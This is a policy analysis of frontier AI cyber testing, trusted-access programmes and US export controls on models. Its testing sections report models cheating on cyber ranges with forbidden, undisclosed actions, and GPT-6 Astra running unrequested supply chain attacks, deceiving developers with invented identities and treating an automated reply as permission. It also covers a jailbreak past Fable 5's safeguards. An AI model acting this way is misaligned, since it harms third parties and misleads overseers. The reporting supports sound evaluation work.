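AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for the office, administrators and researchers. The builders did not deliberately include a route through it. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

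On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved the hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The small samples matter much less here, because even for 11 successes out of 11 the 95% Wilson interval starts at 74%.

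Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

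A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal computers from their starting machine, although they still had no passwords. They could therefore skip breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. AISI plans to fix this and to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

The range was also easier than a well-run company in other ways. Its computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was also unusual, but not easier, in having no cloud services, real users or the forgotten old machines that are common in hospitals.

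AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists only the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol as having attempted the Zero Energy range. The safest comparison for the Astra models is therefore with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That is plausible, but Mythos Preview is not on AISI's list.

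Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, and perhaps probable, that the newest models can break into some British ones without human help.

### What moves a score

Testers can change a model's score a great deal without changing the model, most simply by letting it work for longer. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run of The Last Ones, forty times the limit on its short tasks, and models were still making progress when they ran out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of such a run at about $85 with Opus 4.6. A criminal gang that expects a large ransom could easily pay for a hundred runs, so a score at a fixed budget is closer to the minimum a model can achieve than to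 the maximum.

Results also depend on the tools the model is given. AISI uses a fairly simple program to connect the model to the test computers, and thinks a better program or a human adviser could improve the results. According to OpenAI, AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol live internet access in one set of tests so that the model could download tools as a human attacker would. This made the tests more realistic but also let the model take unauthorised actions outside them.

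Most of these results come from models with some safeguards switched off, so they overstate what a customer can do through an ordinary account. A government also needs scores with the safeguards on. If the safeguards turn a high score into a low one, most of the danger comes from theft of the weights and from jailbreaks.

The lack of defenders probably inflates the models' results the most. In The Last Ones, a model can set off any number of alarms without penalty. In a hospital with a good security team, one alarm might lead someone to disconnect the computer and end the attack. Haigh expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody reacts in time. Many organisations have nobody monitoring their systems overnight, and for them the undefended range may be fairly realistic.

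In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it checked had sometimes cheated on cyber tests, taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate at 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. The models often did not disclose these actions afterwards. Testers who count only captured flags cannot tell a forbidden shortcut from a skilful attack, so someone has to read the records of what the model did.

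A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It might then hold back and look weaker than it is, or attack more freely because it assumes that nothing in the test is real. Testers can search its written reasoning for signs of this, but a model might not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In September 2026 AISI published results on whether GPT-6 Astra carries out attacks without being asked. AISI gave the model a security task in a simulation and checked whether it attacked software outside the permitted area. The model completed a supply chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

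Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

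These percentages measure how often each model carried out such an attack without being told to. Astra might succeed far more than 29.2% of the time if someone instructed it to attack. Capability still affects the percentages, because AISI counts only completed attacks. GPT-5.5's zero could therefore reflect restraint, a lack of skill, or both. Counting attempts as well would help separate the two.

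AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation. It also switched off the software that blocks hacking requests, so the rates do not apply to the public version of Astra. Even so, a test of capability alone would miss this problem. A hospital choosing an AI agent to scan its network needs to know that the agent is skilled enough and that it will stay out of the neighbouring clinic's network.

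### Testing without the developer's permission

Anyone, including a government, can download the weights of an open-weight model. Z.ai, a company based in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that staff downloaded the weights from a public website and ran the model on CAISI's own servers. They did not need Z.ai's permission or its online service. To check that they had set the model up properly, they first reproduced some of Z.ai's published results.

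CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks, it scored 39%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for Mythos Preview. The order of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differs between the two tests, but their five-point gap on the second is small enough to be chance.

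The assessment also shows how much the wording of a request matters. GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating such a purpose.

Details of the set-up also affected the scores. Without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower. In the joint report on Kimi K3 later in July, GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 24% instead of 21%. A difference of this size would not matter much in a research paper, but it could determine whether a model passes a legal threshold.

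AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar conclusion. It put the model four months behind the leading closed models on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on ranges. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the shorter gap held, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh expects open-weight models to gain capabilities like those seen on Zero Energy that year. AISI warns that the past gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger recent jumps.

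Governments can repeat this kind of test as often as they like and check each other's work. However, it usually starts only once the public can download the model, so it gives defenders a warning but comes too late for officials to stop the release.

### What a threshold would have to specify

The threshold for a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409 is not public, but the tests above show what the people setting it would need to decide.

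A written definition is not enough to settle whether a model has reached a given level of capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra. People can reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many", and about whether Zero Energy was "hardened" when a security feature was switched off and nobody was watching.

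Officials would first have to choose the tasks. A benchmark that measures only exploits could miss a model's skill at moving through networks. Officials would also need a supply of new tasks, because old ones may end up in a developer's training data and the best models soon solve them all. Keeping tasks secret helps keep them out of training data, but it does not stop models from becoming good enough to solve them.

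They would then have to specify which safeguards are off, how many tokens the model gets, what tools it has, where in the network it starts and whether anyone defends the network. The same model could fall below the threshold with 2.5 million tokens and exceed it with 100 million. The token limit should probably reflect what a serious attacker would use, which is much more than testers have usually allowed.

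The threshold also needs a success rate and a number of runs. If the rule covered any model that finishes a range at least half the time, it would include a model with 6 successes in 10 runs and exclude one with 3, even though the intervals for both include 50%. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the interval would be about 50% to 69%, just high enough to place the model above the 50% cutoff. At $85 a run, a hundred runs would cost $8,500, a tiny sum for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

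When the result is unclear, someone has to decide whether it is worse to include a model wrongly or to miss a dangerous one. Under OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out", a model counts as above the line unless it is shown to be below it. Requiring proof that a model is above the line would cover fewer models and miss more dangerous ones. Since coverage under the order leads only to a request for early access, wrongly including a model does fairly little harm, and there is a good case for OpenAI's stricter approach.

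Finally, the threshold would have to apply to a particular version of a model. Between April and May, Mythos Preview kept the same name, but its successes on The Last Ones rose from 3 to 6 and it solved a range it had previously failed to solve. A model just below the threshold in March could cross it in April after a few more weeks of training, so officials would need to say how much a model can change before they test it again.

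## Who gets early or less restricted access for defence?

A developer whose model can break into networks can give it to defenders before attackers can get it, or with fewer restrictions. This is called differential access, and developers provide it mainly through trusted access programmes.

### What a head start is worth

*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (an American think tank), argues that if attackers and defenders got a new model on the same day, attackers would probably put it to use first. Attackers have strong motives to adopt it and few obstacles, while many defenders lack the money, the skills or enough trust in the technology. Early access gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers start looking for them.

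The value of that time depends on whether attackers would later find the same flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) offers a rough clue. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model it tested, so each of the rest had been found by at least one other model.

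If defenders find 100 flaws with the restricted model, attackers with other good models could, at that rate, find about 83 of them. If defenders repair half of the 100 first, attackers can still find about 42. In November, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported in open-source software, and if only that share were repaired, attackers could find 73. The calculation assumes that the repaired flaws are no easier to find than the others, and it relies on one firm's experience. Still, it shows that a head start achieves little unless repairs keep up with the discovery of flaws.

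Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt list five gaps in the developers' programmes. Turned around, they are conditions for differential access to work:

- Defenders need the skill to build the model into their daily work, since a login alone repairs nothing.
- The programme has to reach the defenders who matter most. Developers can't easily identify them, because they don't see the government's classified intelligence.
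- Operators must be able to patch what the model finds, or protect the machine in some other way when patching would interrupt an essential service.
- Defenders must be able to afford the model. The memo estimates that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a hospital that could pay for a monthly scan with a small model could afford one with Mythos about every two years.
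- The developer, its contractors and every participant must keep attackers out, because each new participant is another place to steal access from.

The lead must also last long enough for all this to happen.

### Applying for access, step by step

OpenAI publishes unusually detailed terms for its scheme, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products launched in May 2026. There are two tiers, Blue and Red. An application from the hospital at the end of November would have gone roughly as follows.

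An administrator applies on the hospital's behalf and describes its security team and the work it plans to do. OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. These broad factors leave the company a lot of discretion. Buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee approval.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company called Persona next verifies that the hospital is a real organisation. OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides whether the hospital qualifies for Blue, Red or both. A freelance researcher can normally apply only for Blue, and must be at least 18, have a paid account and prove their identity. OpenAI also requires individuals to use a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to log in.

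Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Red adds exploit development and penetration testing, in which a tester breaks into a system with its owner's permission. In both tiers, customers may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. The hospital could examine its own laboratory system but not the neighbouring clinic's, and it couldn't build the model into a service it sells to the clinic.

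Approval alone does not relax the safeguards. An administrator switches Daybreak on for chosen staff or projects, and users generally have to select it for each request. The model then refuses fewer requests, although some safeguards remain. How much changes depends on the model:

| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Normal refusals, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
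| GPT-6.2 Astra | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI changes these rules often. In late November it loosened its rule for GPT-6 Astra, which Blue users could previously use only with normal refusals.

Logging lets the developer check what customers do. Business customers can sometimes arrange for OpenAI to keep no record of their requests, but Daybreak approval does not include this. A customer with such an arrangement must set up a separate safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber, and must connect from a network address on an approved list. In July, Anthropic required everyone in its verification programme to let it retain data. The records create a risk for the hospital, since they may describe flaws it hasn't repaired, and anyone who stole them could use those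 flaws to break in.

OpenAI can also take access away. It gave individual users until 1 October 2026 to get a security key or lose their access, and it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its programming interface in February 2027. Its overview of the programme does not describe how OpenAI deals with a customer suspected of misuse or how that customer could appeal. If the hospital relied on the model to investigate alarms at night, the hospital would need a backup ready.

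These checks are better at confirming who a customer is than what the customer intends. The GTG-1002 group told Claude that it worked for security firms, and a business check would have made that lie much harder to sustain. A security key would help against criminals who steal a customer's password. Neither check stops an approved employee from attacking someone else, so the developer still has to monitor use.

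### Anthropic's partners and OpenAI's applicants

Project Glasswing began with a small group of selected organisations, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. Their software is so widely used that one repair can protect millions of computers whose users have no access to the model. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original fifty or so, subject to its security requirements.

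OpenAI argued for wider access from the start. Its April action plan, as TechInformed summarised it, proposed giving advanced models to trusted defenders under tighter controls instead of keeping them within a small approved group. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) adds that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Under this approach, a freelance researcher can get some access, but less than a bank's security department.

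Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's approach. In August it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks repairs, as *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. In October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which had offered one level of access to less capable models, gained three tiers and began to cover Mythos. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it made verification through this programme the normal route to the model. Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security without joining the programme. It helps them find flaws in code, but they presumably cannot direct it as freely as verified customers can.

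| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First participants | About 50 selected organisations | Security firms, researchers, open-source teams and large businesses |
| Usual route now | Verification programme with three tiers | Application for Blue or Red |
| Most restricted model | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Available without vetting | Fable 5.2, or Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security for Enterprise customers | General models with normal safeguards |
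| Financial help | $35 million fund for open-source security | $1 billion in credits, and half-price Blue access for governments |

Glasswing continues alongside the verification programme. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was still expanding it with US government partners, for organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

Lacking access to the top model may matter less for finding flaws than the publicity suggests. Anthropic asked its models to rediscover 1,829 publicly known flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. The models may have seen some of these flaws in training, and the test does not measure the ability to write exploits. Even so, a hospital with relaxed access to Opus 5.5 would not be far behind one with Mythos 5.2 in finding flaws.

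The safeguards on public models also affect how many defenders need vetting. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, although it still refuses penetration testing and exploit writing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as strong, which would mean the old ones were blocking requests from many harmless users.

### The agency that didn't have the model

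At the end of April 2026, the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA, the agency that warns hospitals about threats, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. The White House was still negotiating with Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon had complicated the government's use of the company's newest models. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer its competing GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal, state and foreign governments.

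Government systems stood to benefit greatly from early or less restricted access. According to Euronews (2026), American security agencies said in June that Mythos had found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems within a few hours. Private companies cannot look for such flaws unless the government gives them access to its systems.

CISA's formal position has improved. The June executive order directed it to help others get covered frontier models where appropriate. In September OpenAI promised Blue access to every verified government entity at half price, with Red available on request at full price. CISA can therefore get OpenAI's models through an ordinary route, but neither the order nor OpenAI's promise guarantees it access to Mythos.

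The military's Cyber Command has tried to avoid depending on any one supplier. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that it was building systems that let operators switch models, even to an open-source Chinese one. A hospital has less money for this, but it can at least avoid designing its whole security process around one developer's product.

### Trusted partners in the United States

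Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that receive a covered model early. The White House says this is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for a hospital, for example, to ask to become one. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer can also choose its partners alone.

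Involving the government makes sense because it may know, for example, that foreign spies are targeting a particular type of water pump, or that several federal departments depend on one obscure program. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt would go further than the order. They want a White House task force to identify the systems that most need help, and they want officials to negotiate agreements with developers that cover today's best models, cheaper models and future ones. They also want agencies to scan software that the government wrote for itself, because Glasswing's partners work mainly on commercial and open-source programs and nobody else is responsible for repairing the government's own.

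Government involvement would not automatically make the choice of partners fairer. Officials could favour large contractors, or exclude a company that had fallen out with the administration. Publishing the selection criteria would reduce this risk without revealing which flaws each partner was looking for.

### The European Blueprint

The European Commission is writing a "European Blueprint for structured access" with ENISA. It has promised the document by the end of 2026, but no text appeared to be public by 4 December. The action plan sets out what the blueprint should contain.

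The Blueprint should give criteria for different types of organisation, including EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers, and explain how to identify them. The same test would not suit all of them. The Commission has not yet said what the criteria will be, but a security company, for example, might have to show that it can control what its staff do for many clients, and a hospital that it can fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

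Applicants would also have to meet security conditions, so that wider access does not create easy targets for thieves. The European Commission plans a mechanism to simplify access for those who qualify. Developers could use it to tell European organisations about new programmes in advance, and organisations with access to a model could use it to share what they learn. At present the hospital has to apply to each developer separately, and may hear about a programme only after it has started.

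The Blueprint should include a contingency plan in case a developer or a foreign government cuts off access. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that American restrictions had already shut out European customers temporarily earlier in the year. The Commission will separately explore joint procurement, in which several countries would buy access together. A joint buyer might negotiate better terms than a single hospital could, but it could not buy a model that the developer refuses to sell.

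Developers will have no legal duty to follow the Blueprint. The Commission has one modest form of influence, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists staged access among the ways to reduce a model's risks. A developer that follows the Blueprint could cite it when explaining its safety measures to the AI Office. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but that power does not help a hospital get access to one.

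ENISA's experience shows why a common route would be useful. By early June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos Preview, but ENISA could not use the model until the EU arranged suitable security, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. On 7 July, three months after Anthropic announced the model, Euronews reported that ENISA and European authorities had gained restricted access following intense lobbying. Security conditions agreed in advance could have shortened the wait, although Anthropic would still have had to offer access.

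### Should companies choose who gets protection?

Two unelected companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, decide which organisations can use their best models for defence. Glasswing had no Indian members at first. Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used around the world (The Tech Portal, *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic included India in its June expansion but did not name the recipients. Unlike a well-connected industry association or the European Commission, a single hospital probably can't lobby for a place.

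The companies can also control what participants tell others. In May, Anthropic loosened Glasswing's rules on sharing information after lawmakers and others complained that the rules could leave smaller organisations worse off. According to Quartz (2026), Josh Gottheimer, the congressman who later proposed compulsory testing, told the company in writing that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic said it had adapted the rules as the programme matured so that participants could share important findings more widely.

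Developers need to be able to refuse customers because they run the models, see the logs and can close an account within minutes. A government committee that approved every user would be much slower and might know less about the applicants. But that does not mean developers should set the criteria for access alone. They could publish the criteria, give reasons for refusals and let an independent reviewer hear appeals, without giving attackers much help.

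Verification programmes improve on a selected list because anyone eligible can at least apply. Data Ingenious, an email company in Jaipur, announced in November that it had obtained access to Mythos 5.2. It did not say which tier it was in, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic allows it to do.

### What a small hospital can use

Smaller organisations benefit when Microsoft or Cisco fixes its products, provided they install the patches. They benefit less if their weaknesses are in old scanners or in software that a local supplier wrote for a few customers, because few of Glasswing's large partners have reason to examine such products.

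OpenAI has made the largest offer to this group. In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak over six months, starting in the United States. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* gives priority to essential services such as water and electricity, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, so a nonprofit hospital should qualify. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, although the offer also includes training and technical support. The hospital could not use the credit to pay an engineer to replace a scanner, and it may have to pay full price for access after six months.

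Many hospitals would do better to hire a security firm than to use the restricted models themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and others as partners that can use the models for clients. The firm keeps control of the model and agrees with the hospital what it may test. This makes up for the hospital's shortage of skills and leaves fewer accounts for criminals to steal. The hospital still has to pay the firm and fix the flaws the firm finds. A failure at one large partner could also expose many clients at once.

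The objection that small operators are left out was strong in April but is weaker now, because many can apply and some can get help with the cost. The offers will be easier to judge when OpenAI reports how many small organisations have used the credits and what they fixed.

### How soon do open-weight models catch up?

Vetting who gets access stops being useful once an attacker can download an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt give a similar figure, three to seven months, for the gap between Chinese and American models.

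AISI's estimate would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. ENISA had access by early July, which would give it a lead of one to four months. If a software maker took the usual 90 days to repair and disclose a flaw, a one-month lead would run out before the patch appeared. Even with a four-month lead, a hospital that needed another month to install the patch would have little or no time left.

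AISI warned that its estimate is only a rough guide to the future. It depends heavily on one model, GLM-5.2, and on laboratory tests. Criminals may need more time to set up a model and learn to use it, or less time if they steal a login to a better one.

Closed models can also shorten the head start. Within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to it on cyber benchmarks. OpenAI used safeguards to keep most customers from using those abilities, so Anthropic's head start then depended partly on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

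Defenders can keep their advantage after attackers catch up with one model, because developers keep releasing better ones. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with its models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found. Defenders who get every new model promptly can stay a few months ahead of attackers who rely on open-weight models. Three months of negotiation over each release would use up most of that lead, which is a good reason for access agreements to cover future models.

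Open-weight models help defenders whom developers have refused access to restricted models. A hospital, for example, could download one without applying and run it without describing its security flaws to a company in another country. It would still need suitable computers and someone skilled enough to use them. A criminal gang would need the same, but is less likely to have to wait for the next annual budget to pay for them.

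## What happens when access stops at a national border?

A developer can only give a model to people its government allows it to serve. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so a hospital in Ohio that used Fable 5 would have lost it that evening, as would a hospital in Manchester.

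### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

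Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The Commerce Department then sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could use either model.

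The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took effect at once. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The letter covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

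Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from China. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

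| Date in 2026 | What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce restricts foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disables both | Company statement, and the letter as published by Bloomberg |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations | Company statement, and press reports quoting the letter |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request | Company statement |
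| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Company statement, and a letter seen by Reuters |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, and Mythos 5 stays with approved US organisations | Company statement |
| 7 July | OpenAI opens the GPT-5.6 preview to users around the world | Press reports of a company announcement |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | Press reports |

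The approval of 26 June also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Until then, under the first letter, a foreign engineer could lose access to a model she had helped to build.

To get the rest of the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable and later models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes earlier access for government testers, computing power for their research, and participation in the Treasury's clearinghouse.

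Foreign defenders did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the legal controls ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for Glasswing's international partners. On 11 July, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reported that only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos 5. The interruption for defenders abroad therefore lasted at least four weeks. Four weeks is nearly a quarter of the lead of about four months that the previous section estimated defenders with early access might have over attackers using open-weight models.

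### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 without an export order. The company showed officials the model before the launch and, at their request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI said at the time that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

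OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were foreign. CAISI examined the model again before officials cleared a wider release, according to Axios, as cited in The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff*. A government can make a request more easily than it can issue an order, because a request needs no legal basis and nobody can challenge it in court. A request is also hard for a company to refuse two weeks after a competitor lost its best product overnight.

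Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, thought that the episode underscored the lack of consistent rules. Part of the difficulty is that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what people can do with existing tools?
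- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone else find or obtain the technique?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. With a common scale, officials and companies could at least see which of these points they disagree about. But the companies drafting the scale have products at stake, so somebody independent should check the scores.

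### Is an answer from a model an export?

Executive Order 14409 ruled out a licensing system for new models ten days before the letter, but Commerce used export law to impose a licence requirement on two models. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* later examined the legal argument.

Commerce can confidentially notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter to Anthropic cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the restriction applied to foreigners from every country, including close allies. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

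Under American rules, a company can export controlled technology without sending it abroad, by revealing it to a foreigner in the United States. This is called a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows secret source code to a French colleague, the law may treat it as though she had sent the code to France.

A customer who asks Fable 5 a question never sees its source code or weights. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. On this reading, Commerce had no authority to stop foreigners in the United States from using the model.

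Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay answers that people can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs.

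Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, was more favourable to the government and called the legal framework "facially plausible". It published that view before the letter became public, so it could not consider Commerce's odd choice of regulation. The Harvard essay makes the better argument about the text Commerce actually used. A company sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. Even controls with a weak legal basis can work for a few weeks, because a developer facing penalties will comply before challenging them.

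Reddie also points out the odd result that Commerce restricted a model whose developer can monitor its users and close their accounts, while anyone abroad could still download a weaker open-weight model that nobody monitors. Export restrictions have so far not covered open-weight models because nobody can contain such models once they are public.

### What the British testers missed

AISI had access to the models at the centre of these disputes. It helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and had tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by early August, but problems arose with the next releases.

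Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to it. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites Politico's unnamed sources, who said the White House had asked both companies to hold the three models back from AISI until American officials had tested them. The sources said the request came from the National Cyber Director's office.

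The evidence is therefore stronger for Mythos 5.1 than for the other three models. Infosecurity Magazine later stated as fact that the Trump administration had blocked all testers outside the United States. But *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

A senior US official told Politico that the request reflected a policy applied to every new frontier model. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so if there is such a policy, it does not always keep AISI out until after release. American officials may have finished with Astra sooner.

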